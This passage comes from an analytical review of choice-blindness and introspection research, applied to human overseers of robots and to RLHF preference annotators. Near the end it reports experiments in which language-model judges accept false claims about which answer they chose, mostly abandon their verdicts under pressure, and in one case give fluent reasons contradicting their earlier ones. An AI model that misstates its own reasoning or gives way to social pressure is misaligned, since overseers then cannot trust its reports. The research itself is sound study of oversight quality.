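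The more consistent the evidence behind the decision was, the more often people stuck to their own choice when the cue contradicted it. Confident wrong reports tended to come from trials where the evidence was weak and noisy, even compared with trials that led to hesitant wrong reports.

The decoder's errors complicate this, because a decoder that is right 78% of the time is wrong on more than one trial in five. When it was wrong on a trial with an opposite cue, the cue showed the image the person had really attended to. If the person then reported that image, truthfully and confidently, the researchers counted the report as a confabulation. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *a* be the probability that someone reports truthfully when the cue shows what they attended to, and *b* the probability when it shows the other image. If the decoder was right on 78% of trials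 whatever people did, then

0.71 = 0.78*a* + 0.22(1 − *b*)

0.57 = 0.78*b* + 0.22(1 − *a*)

which gives *a* ≈ 0.82 and *b* ≈ 0.68. A false cue thus raised the share of wrong reports from about 18% to about 32%. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *a* − *b* = 0.14, and this holds for any decoder accuracy, so the influence of the cue is real. But the number of confabulations is much less certain. On these figures, about 18 of every 43 reports that counted as confabulations were true. If the decoder did worse when people could switch their attention freely, as Rebouillat and his co-authors acknowledge it might have, even more of them were.

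The same errors would tend to produce the finding about confidence, because people who report their choice accurately and then see a cue confirming it have good reason to be confident. Rebouillat and his colleagues compared the strength of the evidence for the decoder's right and wrong answers during practice, when they knew which image each person was supposed to attend to, and found no difference. They also removed the trials on which people seemed to have switched late, and their results held. Neither check identifies the other trials on which the decoder was wrong, so the claim that people are most confident when they confabulate needs testing with a better measure of what they decided.

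The effect of the cue probably also depends on how much people trust its source. Rebouillat and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants noticed far more swaps when the experimenter seemed overwhelmed by a faked computer fault than when she seemed in control of the equipment. An official incident log is presumably more like the experimenter who seemed in control. If an overseer has seen "speed" in the log before she answers, her confidence in her answer partly reflects the log.

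### Remembering the original choice

People may accept swaps because they have forgotten what they chose. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014) tested this with 88 people, most of them psychology students, who rated how sympathetic 20 women's faces looked on a scale from 1 to 10. A computer then showed each face again with its rating, and participants typed reasons for ten of the ratings. The program had changed three of these ten by three points. Participants pointed out the error in 107 of 264 cases (40.5%). After some unrelated questionnaires, the researchers told them that some ratings had been changed and asked them to recall the originals.

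People repeated the false ratings from memory in fewer than 3% of cases, which suggests that the false ratings had not replaced the real ones in memory. They recalled the original rating exactly about 46% of the time, whether or not the program had changed it, and came within a point of it 84.5% of the time when it had been changed. They recalled the original exactly in 43% of cases where they had accepted the false rating without comment and 52% where they had objected, a gap that could easily be chance. The false ratings did shift people's memories slightly in the direction of the change. Remembered ratings were on average about half a point from the original when the program had changed it and about a quarter of a point when it had not.

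The researchers acknowledge that participants may have rated the faces again without trying to remember, in which case similar ratings would show only that their tastes were stable. Even so, forgetting seems unlikely to explain the whole effect, because many people defended a rating of 4 and could say minutes later that they had given a 7. They may not have compared the two ratings at the time, or they may have noticed the difference and kept quiet. This experiment could not reveal whether people kept quiet, because the researchers counted a detection only when someone pointed out the error during the task.

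### Noticing and saying nothing

Covert detection is noticing a swap without saying so. A computer version of the face experiment, run in Singapore, gave the first hint of how common it might be. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014), 32 people went through five swaps each. Only 12 of them objected to any swap during the task, and together they objected to 27 of the 160 swaps (16.9%), close to the 13% in the original study. But when a form at the end asked whether there had been any problems with the task, another 12 described the swaps, bringing the total to three quarters of the participants. Taya and colleagues caution that some of these later reports may have been guesses or confabulations.

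Grassi and colleagues designed two experiments to settle the question. In the first, 41 people looked at 30 pairs of colour photographs and chose the one in each pair that they thought had scored higher in a photography competition. After a short pause, the screen showed either the picture they had chosen or, on eight trials, the one they had rejected. The picture stayed up for five seconds before they explained their choice aloud, which gave them time to notice a swap. Meanwhile, an eye-tracker recorded the size of their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. The second experiment had 23 participants and used greyscale photographs of women's faces, as most earlier studies had. After each experiment, the researchers explained the swaps and asked participants to mark the pairs they thought had been swapped on a sheet showing all of them.

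| | Colour photographs (41 people) | Greyscale faces (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps reported at once | 185 of 328 (56%) | 110 of 184 (60%) |
| Swaps reported at once or afterwards | 302 of 328 (92%) | 132 of 184 (72%) |
| Unreported swaps that people marked on the sheet | 115 of 138 (83%) | 20 of 68 (29%) |
| Reported swaps that people marked on the sheet | 86% | 53% |
| Genuine pictures that people marked by mistake | 3% | 9% |

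With colour photographs, people noticed nearly all the swaps but objected to little more than half. Only ten of the 41 said anything about the first swap, but 31 marked it on the sheet. During the task, ten people mentioned no swaps, 23 mentioned some, and eight mentioned all of them. Learning the purpose of an experiment can distort people's memory of it, so the most convincing evidence is what participants said before they were told. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything special, 30 of the 41 brought up the swaps themselves.

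Most of the people who spoke up about only some of the swaps said they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the program was faulty. Of the ten who never spoke up, nine had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. One participant was surprised by the first two swaps and said that this was not the picture they had chosen, but then explained the choice anyway.

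The pupil recordings fit this account, but they are weaker evidence than what the participants said. In both experiments, pupils were wider after a swapped picture than after a genuine one, even when the person said nothing. In the first, the researchers could tell swapped pictures from genuine ones 65.5% of the time from pupil size alone, but they could not tell whether the person had spoken up. Another group had already found wider pupils after swaps that people did not report, and attributed this to mental effort without awareness. Pupil size alone cannot distinguish that from conscious surprise. The first experiment also had only 16 usable recordings of swaps that people neither reported nor marked, too few to show whether anyone reacts to a swap they truly miss.

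Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had covertly detected 65.5% of all the unreported swaps, but this average combines 83% for colour photographs with 29% for faces. The figure for faces is probably too low, because people later marked only 53% of the face swaps that they had reported aloud, and so had certainly noticed. If people who kept quiet remembered the swaps they noticed equally well, and marked the rest by mistake as often as they marked genuine pictures, the share *p* of unreported swaps that they noticed satisfies

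0.53*p* + 0.09(1 − *p*) = 0.29

which puts *p* at a little under a half. The same calculation for the colour photographs gives nearly all of them. On these rough figures, people still missed about one face swap in five altogether, so some choice blindness remains, at least with unfamiliar faces.

Covert detection in the 2005 experiment is harder to estimate. Objecting meant telling an experimenter across the table that he had handed over the wrong card, and Grassi and colleagues argue that people are reluctant to make such an accusation. But the interviewer gave people several chances to mention the swaps, and the total detection rate still rose only from 13% to 26%. Most of those who said they had noticed nothing were also sure that they would catch a swap, which would be a strange claim if they had just kept quiet about three of them. The greyscale faces were probably hard to remember by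 the time of the interview, so some detections may have gone uncounted. The original result therefore probably includes both people who missed the swap and people who noticed it but said nothing, in unknown proportions.

Covert detection weakens the claim that people do not know what they chose, but it does much less to support their explanations. The eight people who knowingly gave reasons for the wrong picture were not confabulating, but their reasons were still false accounts of their choices, and a reader of the transcript could not have told them from sincere ones. An agent trained on such reasons learns the same wrong lesson whether or not the speaker knew they were false.

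The remedy depends on whether the overseer notices the swap. An overseer in the warehouse system may realize that she is seeing the wrong clip but explain the puddle anyway, assuming that the software has mixed up the clips or that the manager wants a comment on this one too. Asking her "Is this the stop you made?" before asking why would give her an easy way to say no. Grassi and colleagues recommend something similar for experiments, where reporting a swap should be no harder than staying silent. The question doesn't help an overseer who hasn't noticed, so someone would have to compare the clip's time and place with the robot's own record of when it stopped.

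## Choices between homes and films, where people often knew their reasons

Most decisions, including most decisions to stop a robot, concern things that really differ, unlike the identical stockings, and involve no secret swaps. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested how well people know their own reasons for such choices in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. In three studies, 723 people chose repeatedly between two homes to rent or two films, then reported how they had been choosing. In two more, 421 other people watched a record of those choices and tried to work out how the choosers had decided.

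The researchers used a form of policy capturing rather than planting a cause, a method psychologists have also applied to doctors. On each of 100 trials, a table compared two options on nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. People had to wait seven seconds before choosing. In the first study everyone saw the same pairs of homes, and in the second each person saw a different set. The third used real films, which users of a film database had rated for things like plot and dialogue, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. The instructions told people to pay attention to how they chose, but not that they would have to describe it.

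Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute, ticked those they had cared about at all, and picked the one they had used most. They also said which direction they preferred, for example more traffic or less. Finally, they read descriptions of three shortcuts and said how well each described what they had done. The shortcuts were basing the choice on a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute that counts, and noting which option is better on each attribute while ignoring by how much.

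### Comparing two sets of weights

The full method, without shortcuts, gives each attribute a weight *w*ⱼ between −1 and 1 and scores each option by adding up its weighted attributes:

*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

Here *x*ⱼ is the option's value on attribute *j*, scaled to run from 0 to 1. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model gives only a probability of choosing option A over option B:

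P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*V*_A − *V*_B)))

The larger *β* is, the more reliably the person takes the option with the higher score. For each participant, the researchers found the weights that best explained the 100 choices, then compared them with the weights the participant reported.

This example uses a made-up person and only four attributes. The last column gives the guess of a stranger who knows nothing about her, only that most people like space, good kitchens and gardens, and dislike traffic.

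| Attribute | Weight fitted to her choices | Weight she reports | Stranger's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Traffic | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Garden | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Her reported weights correlate at 0.95 with the fitted ones, but she greatly overstates the kitchen's weight. That mistake can change which home the weights favour. Suppose home A scores 0.9 for size, 0.3 for its kitchen and 0.8 for traffic, home B scores 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3 on the same features, and their gardens are equal. Her fitted weights favour A by 0.46 to 0.38, but her reported weights favour B by 0.69 to 0.59.

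The stranger's guess correlates at 0.73 with the fitted weights, even though the stranger knows nothing about her. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that people have looked into their own minds, so the studies needed to compare them with outsiders.

The researchers fitted the full method and the five workable combinations of shortcuts to each person's choices, then calculated how probable each of the six methods was, given those choices. In tests on simulated choosers, the procedure identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them and recovered the choosers' weights almost perfectly, so it works for people who consistently use one of the six methods. Only 40% of the real participants seemed to use the full method. Earlier studies of this kind of choice had assumed that everyone did, so they probably made people look less aware of their reasons than they were.

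### How accurate the reports were

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone (237 people) | Homes, different pairs for each person (251) | Films (235) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of reported with fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, counting only each person's three weightiest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
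| People who reported their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the participants in the home studies seemed to decide on a single attribute, compared with 15% in the film study. Those participants only had to name that attribute to get a correlation of 1, and most of them could. This is the closest the experiment comes to an overseer's stated reason, such as "It was going too fast", which also names one feature. But people who used several attributes were nearly as accurate. The second row of the table is the fairer measure of their accuracy, and the third row shows that it did not come only from knowing which attributes they had ignored.

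The way Morris and colleagues combined the answers probably improved the match between reported and fitted weights somewhat. People had reported their weights in three formats, and the researchers averaged these by the same procedure as the fitted weights, counting each format more or less depending on which decision method the person's choices suggested. If someone's choices suggested that she relied on a single attribute, her score depended mainly on the attribute she had picked out, and less on her ratings of the others. The researchers say that other ways of analysing the weights gave similar results.

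People were less accurate about their method than about their weights. They identified which of six methods they had used two to three times as often as the one in six expected from random guessing, but more than half still got something wrong. People who used a given shortcut were only about twice as likely to report it as people who did not. An engineer who only wants to know which features mattered to an overseer can tolerate these errors. They are a problem if the agent also has to learn how the features combine, for example whether a slight preference on one feature counts a little or not at all.

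These figures are much better than specialists expected, though none of them is a mismatch rate. The researchers described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were the least accurate, predicting 0.32 on average. The forecast for method, 36%, was almost exactly right. The scientists may not have foreseen how many people would choose by a single attribute, but their forecasts were also too low for the people who used several.

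### Strangers who saw the same choices

Morris and colleagues gave their observers much more information than the job-applicant study gave its observers, who never saw the file. Each observer was paired with one chooser and went through all 100 of that person's choices, waiting the same seven seconds and then pressing the button the chooser had pressed. The observers then answered the same questions about the chooser's weights and method. Unlike the choosers, they earned a bonus for accuracy.

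The choosers still did better than the observers. Their average correlation was 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. The choosers' reported weights explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights for homes, and five times as much for films. The choosers were also more likely to report the whole method correctly.

If people had only inferred their reasons from their choices, or from common ideas about what makes a good home, the observers should have matched them, since they had the same choices to study, the same common ideas and a better incentive. The observers did not, so the choosers knew something more. Inference and common ideas still seem to allow fairly accurate guesses, since paid strangers reached 0.63 for homes.

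Choosers may have known their reasons without watching themselves decide. A woman who has always hated small flats could report that size weighed heavily in her choices just by remembering that dislike. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and because observers of similar age, race and background to their choosers did no better than other observers. The second check is weak, since two people can share all of that and disagree about small flats. The researchers say their data do not rule the explanation out. The source of the knowledge matters little to someone who wants to know what an overseer generally reacts to, because a true answer is useful either way. It matters more for explaining why an overseer stopped an agent on a particular occasion, because their settled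 opinion of themselves may not apply to that case.

### Some people knew far less than others

Individual accuracy varied widely around these averages, from almost perfect to worse than chance. The method participants used, how well the model fitted them and how well they understood the questions together explained at most about a quarter of the variation. The researchers also measured attention, reasoning ability, experience with the kind of choice and how much insight people thought they had into themselves, but none of these reliably predicted accuracy. Some of the variation must be noise, because a correlation over nine attributes is imprecise, and nobody retested the same people to see how much of the variation would persist.

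To find out which overseers know their own reasons, a warehouse manager would therefore have to compare each overseer's explanations with enough of that overseer's own decisions. She could not identify them by asking who considers themselves self-aware or by picking the most intelligent.

### How many choices it takes

Morris and colleagues used 100 choices because their simulations showed that they needed about that many to measure one person's weights and method. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) argue in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* that making more than 100 choices tires people and pushes them towards deciding on a single attribute, which they might not do in real life. The high share of single-attribute choosers in the home studies fits this worry. Cash and Oppenheimer asked for only 14 choices, each between three options with six attributes, and compensated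 by using the whole sample to inform each person's estimate.

For each attribute, they correlated the reported weights with the fitted ones across people, so their figures are not directly comparable with 0.80, which is a correlation across attributes within one person. The correlations averaged about 0.5 for homes, jobs, colleges and romantic partners. To see what perfect self-knowledge would look like, they simulated people who chose exactly according to their reported weights. The simulated correlations were only 0.59 to 0.65, and in three of the four areas the difference from real people could have been chance. On this measure, 14 choices are barely enough to distinguish someone who knows her weights perfectly from someone who knows them moderately well. Another measure separated real people from simulated ones better. Reported and fitted weights implied different choices 14% to 17% of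 the time for real people, against 6% to 7% for simulated people.

In one study, 239 participants came back a day or two later and did the task again with new homes. The weights fitted to their choices changed a good deal between the two sessions, with an average correlation of 0.47, while the weights they reported were steadier, at 0.76. Weights fitted on the first day predicted 84% of the second day's choices, and weights reported on the first day predicted 82%; random guessing would have got 33%. Asking people for their weights therefore predicted their later choices nearly as well as watching them make 14 choices. But the predictions from reported weights also partly relied on the fitted model, which the researchers used to decide which level of each attribute a person liked best.

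A study of food choices found much less self-knowledge. In *What You Bring to the Table*, an undergraduate thesis from the Claremont Colleges, Farber (2026) had 471 people each make 27 choices between two foods that varied on nine attributes, and rank the attributes by importance. Only 12.9% gave the top rank to the attribute their choices suggested mattered most to them, compared with 11.1% expected from random picking. Farber concludes that people have limited awareness of what drives their food choices.

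But 27 choices may be too few to find anyone's top attribute. Suppose someone consistently weighs five attributes in the proportions 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and knows it, and that each attribute is equally likely to favour either food. When the top attribute and one of the next two favour different foods, the other attributes often tip the balance, and this person follows the top attribute only five times in eight. About 13 of the 27 choices would involve a conflict between the top attribute and a given one of the next two, and the person would side with the lesser attribute in most of them about 18% of the time. Because there are two such lesser attributes, counting which attribute agreed with the choices most often would pick the wrong one for roughly a third of such people. With 100 choices, each lesser attribute would match more choices than the top one only about 3% of the time.

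This does not fully explain the low match rate for food. Farber could not classify 53.8% of participants as following any systematic strategy. If all of them matched only by luck, and everyone else had perfect self-knowledge and weights like those above, the overall match would still be about 37%. Flatter weights would lower that figure, but the observed rate was much lower, at 12.9%. Perhaps people misjudged what drove their choices. They may also have ranked the attributes by what ought to matter in food, putting health first while choosing for taste. Or many of them may have had no top attribute to report, because what they cared about shifted from one choice to the next. The thesis is a single unreplicated study, and its match rate can't distinguish between these possibilities.

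An overseer may also stop a robot because of several mild worries. If none mattered much more than the others, the question "What was the main reason?" has no good answer, however well she knows herself.

### From homes to a warehouse floor

Morris and colleagues gave participants a table naming all nine attributes that could explain their choices, and listed them again in the questions afterwards. An overseer has no such list, so she has to pick out the bearing's noise from everything else in the building and then think of it as a possible reason. The researchers suspect that people are less aware of attributes that nobody has spelled out.

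Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, studied influences that no table lists. They gave 727 people tasks that produce 11 well-known biases, including anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their estimate towards it, and the halo effect, in which one good quality improves people's opinion of the others. People then said whether and how each bias had influenced them. Their reports correlated at only 0.3 to 0.45 with the actual influence. That is well below the figures for homes, though the two measures differ, and still clearly above zero. Many individuals were almost perfectly accurate.

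Seven seconds is also long enough for people to compare two homes row by row and notice that they are doing it, whereas an overseer may have less than one. Making a hundred similar choices in a row gives people time to settle on a rule and remember it, much as the card-sorters in Ericsson and Simon's review could state the rule they were applying. An overseer's stops may be days apart and have little in common. Morris and colleagues point out that repetition could instead make choices habitual and so harder to report. They can't tell from their design which effect was stronger.

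A manager could tell overseers at the start of a shift to pay attention to how they make their choices, as the studies told participants to do. But every participant received this instruction, so nobody knows how much it contributed to their accuracy, and an overseer who is watching herself has less attention for the robot. The participants also had no reason to hide how much a kitchen mattered to them. The researchers expect people to be less accurate, or less candid, about choices that could reveal a social bias, and the same may be true of an overseer explaining to her manager why she halted the line.

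The most important difference is that participants described how they had chosen across 100 trials, while an overseer's stated reason explains a single stop. Suppose a woman nearly always takes the larger home, and correctly reports a heavy weight on size. On trial 63 the two homes are almost the same size, and she takes the one with less traffic. If someone asks her about that choice and she says "size", she is describing her usual habit instead of her reason for that choice. She would still score high in the 100-choice studies, which would not detect the mistake.

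## Swapped answers in preference labelling for language models

The studies of homes and films could not check the reason someone gave for a particular choice. Developers of language models collect such reasons when they gather preference labels. A paid worker, called an annotator, reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better answer. The label records only which answer won. Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that scores answers, so that its scores predict the labels, and they train the language model to write answers that score well. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers usually turn two answers' scores into the probability that an annotator prefers one of them by using the same kind of formula that Morris and colleagues fitted to choices between homes, with each answer's score in place of a home's weighted sum of attributes.

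Some developers also ask annotators to explain their choices. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), sixteen annotators with master's degrees or higher compared pairs of long research reports. For each pair they gave a label and one to three sentences "recording the dominant reason for the choice". They first had to agree with at least 80% of a set of reference labels. The guidelines encouraged them to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair and did not allow ties. The label resembles an overseer's stop, which shows that she objected but not what she objected to. The sentences are stated reasons, like her explanation "It was going too fast".

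### A page that showed the rejected answer

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), a March preprint, adapted the face-swapping trick to preference labelling. Fifty people from Prolific, an online marketplace for paid study participants, each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations that Anthropic released with human labels. After ten of these choices, a new page showed a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. On four of those ten pages, the answer shown was the one the person had rejected.

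Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and all 18 objections came from 11 of the 50 participants. Wu gives a 95% interval of 86% to 94% for the share of swaps that passed without objection. That interval is calculated as if the 200 swaps were independent, but because so few people made all the objections, the real uncertainty must be larger. Nine other participants said nothing at the time but described the swap in a questionnaire at the end. Some covert detection therefore happens with text as well as with photographs, but we can't tell from the questionnaire how many swaps those nine had noticed.

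In this experiment, the swap changed only the page shown after people had clicked on the answer they preferred. A company that ran the same interface by mistake would still have the labels people meant to give, along with 200 doubtful justifications. Wu argues that covert detection makes no difference in practice, because an annotator who notices the swap and keeps quiet leaves the same corrupted label as one who misses it. That would be true if the platform had also replaced the stored label. As in the face experiments, the share of swaps that people let pass (here 91%) is not the mismatch rate, which depends on which answer their justifications described.

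### What the justifications described

Wu used several language models to classify which answer each justification was about, giving them the justification and both answers but not whether the person had objected.

| What the justification said | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That the page showed the wrong answer | 18 | 9% |
| Something found in the answer the person had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Something found in the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
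| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

The 42 justifications in the third row are the clearest cases of made-up reasons. They praise something missing from the answer the person chose, such as a clear list of steps when only the rejected answer had a list, so that feature cannot have caused the choice. One prompt asked why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The annotator chose an answer about the planet Venus, which shines in the morning sky and which people came to associate with the Devil. The page then displayed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The annotator praised this as "specific and accurate information". This stated reason has a precision of zero, and it praises an answer that Wu counts as factually wrong.

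The 69 justifications that fit the original choice are harder to score. One annotator wrote that the answer went into more detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which was true of the answer they had picked but not of the one on the page. Wu attributes such cases to implicit memory. Having just read both answers, some of these annotators may have written what they remembered without reading the page. Their reasons could be true, but a person can remember what an answer said without knowing which part of it made them choose it. The 71 vague justifications, such as "Good response. I like it", name no feature of the answer, so an engineer can learn nothing from them.

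In the remaining 111 justifications, annotators named something specific without objecting, and in 42 of these (38%) what they named can't have been the cause. This is a minimum mismatch rate, and it applies only to swapped pages. On an ordinary page, an annotator who makes up a reason by looking at the text will mention something the chosen answer does contain, so nobody could tell the made-up reason from a true one.

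The classification should also have been tested on the 300 justifications that the same 50 people wrote for unswapped choices. The models sorted only the 200 from swapped pages, so it is unclear how often they would have matched an ordinary justification to the wrong answer. They did make mistakes, as 13 justifications changed category when Wu had three more models review the ones that seemed to describe the swapped answer.

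It is also unclear how far the figures apply to working annotators. They come from a single-author preprint on 50 online workers, who lost nothing by choosing badly. The workers' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%, so many of their preferences were probably weak, and weak preferences seem the easiest to swap unnoticed. The page explicitly told them something false and hid the other answer, whereas professional platforms often keep both answers on the screen, as Wu notes. It also rejected very short or repetitive text, so people with nothing to say had to come up with something. Annotators who spend ten minutes on a pair of research reports would presumably catch more swaps.

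### Language models told they had chosen the other answer

Many developers now use language models as judges in place of human annotators, and Wu tested whether the models do better. Fifteen models from eight companies each compared 200 pairs of answers and explained their choices. In the next message, the experimenter told the model it had chosen the answer it had rejected ("Great, so you preferred Response…") and asked it to elaborate. A control version used the same words but named the answer the model had chosen. A third version also named the chosen answer, but added that the other one was much better and that the model should reconsider.

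Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in between 4% and 33%. Comparing these rates with people's is unfair, because the models could look back at their own choices and explanations in the conversation, while the human annotators had one answer in front of them and no transcript. When Wu had the models initially give only a label, without an explanation, four of them accepted false attributions significantly more often, with DeepSeek-R1 rising from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models stayed close to perfect and one did better than before. The preprint's abstract describes blindness surging "from near-zero to over 50%", which fits DeepSeek-R1 but not the group.

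A model that accepts the false attribution can give fluent reasons that contradict its earlier ones. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 chose answer B, writing that it steered the conversation towards practical steps and that answer A was unhelpful and repetitive. After the experimenter thanked it for preferring A, it described A as direct and focused and B as a confusing tangent. This happened in one of 100 trials, and the model detected the false attribution in the other 99.

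Wu also reports that models accepted swapped answers more often when their preference was weak, as people seem to. But Wu counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the dataset's human label, which is a poor measure of how strongly the model preferred its choice.

Most models gave in under pressure, and the median rate among the thirteen that received the correct version of this test was 91.4%. This is a different failing, since a model that yields to an objection has not mistaken what it chose. It may be more useful for studying stated reasons, though, because the cause of the reversal is known. The control version only asks the model to elaborate, so any extra reversals must come from the remark about the other answer. A model that explains its new verdict purely by the quality of the answers leaves out that cause. Wu classified the replies only by whether the model gave in, so how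 often models give such explanations is unknown. All fifteen models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Flipped labels are not wrong reasons

In a last set of experiments, Wu measured how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu switched the winner and loser in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, then trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters. On 8,552 untouched pairs, Wu recorded how often each model gave the human's choice the higher score (its accuracy) and how much higher that score was on average (its margin). Flipping about 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's margin, and flipping about 33% halved the larger one's. Accuracy fell much less. The smaller model lost 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels flipped and 4.5 points with 30% flipped.

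The formula that turns scores into probabilities explains most of this. Suppose that annotators prefer answer A with probability *P*, and someone then flips a share *s* of all labels at random. The share of labels that favour A becomes

*P*′ = *s* + (1 − 2*s*)*P*

If *P* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.22, then *P*′ is about 0.67. Answer A still wins most of the time, so a model that fits the labels ranks the two answers as before, but the gap in scores for 67% is half the gap for 80%. A halved margin need not change which of several answers is chosen as best, because that choice depends only on their order. On this calculation the margin should halve by the time a quarter of the labels are wrong, however close the pair, so the larger model's 33% must also reflect something about how it learned. The 4.5-point loss of accuracy is small but real, at about a quarter of the 17 points that separated the smaller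 model from guessing.

None of this measures the effect of wrong reasons. A flipped label marks the wrong answer as better, but an annotator can choose the right answer and still make up a reason that credits the wrong feature. Random flips also largely cancel out, as the formula shows, but made-up reasons may not if annotators take them from shared ideas about what is plausible, as Nisbett and Wilson argue.

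Wu's preprint suggests that label errors change a model's rankings more when they follow a pattern. Flipping a random 30% of labels led the smaller model to rank 20% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. When the flipped 30% were the pairs with the narrowest margins, the figure was 40%. These were errors in labels, though, and no model in the preprint learned from the justifications.

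### Reasons for labels that nobody swapped

Outside such experiments, researchers can compare what annotators write with how the two answers differed. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks data into a few simple components, to describe the differences between paired answers. For each dataset it learned 32 features, such as offering concrete steps or stressing sustainability, and about four of them apply to any one pair. In one dataset, Community Alignment, some annotators had explained their choices in writing, and the researchers did not give these explanations to the network. For 5,000 pairs, a language model checked whether the explanation matched any of the features that applied. It did for 60.4% of pairs, compared with 33.3% when the researchers substituted four features that did not apply.

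Some of those matches must be due to chance. If every explanation either identifies one of the listed differences or matches at the chance rate, about 41% identify one. The other 59% are not necessarily wrong, because many explanations were very short and 32 features cannot cover every difference between two texts. Movva and colleagues, who cite Nisbett and Wilson on how badly people describe their own reasoning, found the degree of agreement surprising.

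The test is lenient, however, because two answers may differ in a respect that had nothing to do with the choice. The researchers add that they cannot be sure the features cause anyone's preferences. The features also predict preferences only moderately well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.67 on average, compared with 0.77 for a conventional reward model.

An annotator's stated reason can sometimes explain a choice better than a statistical pattern does. In a regression on Community Alignment, answers that stressed sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. The examples suggested that this was because sustainability was irrelevant to what people had asked, not because annotators were hostile to the environment. An earlier version of the same work, *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), reports that 75% of the annotators placed themselves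 in the political centre or on the left. An annotator who wrote that the answer had wandered off the subject would have explained the choice better than the regression did.

What annotators write also depends on their instructions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a keyword search of a large set of written justifications, in which 49.4% mentioned correctness, 49.5% coherence and 31.2% how wordy the answer was. Wordiness came up more often for programming questions (38.0%), probably, the paper suggests, because the guidelines for code asked annotators to consider whether an answer had enough explanatory comments. The guidelines may have changed what annotators cared about, or only what they thought worth writing down, and we can't tell which from keyword counts.

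### Tone, and a video seen beforehand

Almost anyone would give correctness as a reason for preferring an answer, but the preference may have another cause. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used hidden instructions to make models that are now old, such as Llama 2, sound authoritative in some answers and hesitant in others. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers checked 300 examples of each type of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in the authoritative answers. They reported more factual errors in the hesitant answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

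A crowdworker who prefers the confident answer "because it is more accurate" is like the overseer who stopped a robot for a wet floor that was only glare. She reports her belief correctly, but the answer's tone produced it. She might have chosen differently if the tone had been normal, so tone counts as a cause by the definition used for interventions, while accuracy doesn't if the answer was no more accurate than its rival. Nobody asked these crowdworkers for their reasons, and the researchers used their own judgment as the standard of truth, which they acknowledge is not strictly unbiased.

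Hosking and colleagues also used a form of policy capturing to estimate how much each type of error lowered an answer's overall score. Refusing to answer lowered scores the most, and factual errors lowered them far less. Half of the justifications in *HelpSteer3-Preference* mention correctness, but the comparison doesn't show that annotators exaggerate how much they care about it, because the two studies had different people judging different answers. Crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors than about any other type (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, against 0.94 for refusals), and unreliable measurement by itself makes an estimated weight smaller.

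Something outside the two options can also influence which one people choose. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people compared pairs of clips from a driving simulator. The car drove legally in every clip, but quickly in some and more cautiously in others. Beforehand, a random third of the participants watched a video of the car driving well, another third watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the rest watched no video. Those who saw the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who saw good driving, but the effect was small, and neither group differed reliably from those who saw no video. The researchers analysed only 138 of their 259 participants, and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence.

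An annotator who had to explain such a choice would probably describe the two clips, neither of which shows the crash. She could also say that she doubted the car could manage the faster route, which would be a good answer because the crash video presumably lowered her opinion of the car. Dandekar and colleagues did not ask for a reason after each choice, so we don't know how many annotators would have said this. Similarly, an overseer who watched a robot drop its crates on Monday may be quicker to stop a robot on Tuesday and give its speed as the reason.

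### The same answer, scored 10 and then 100

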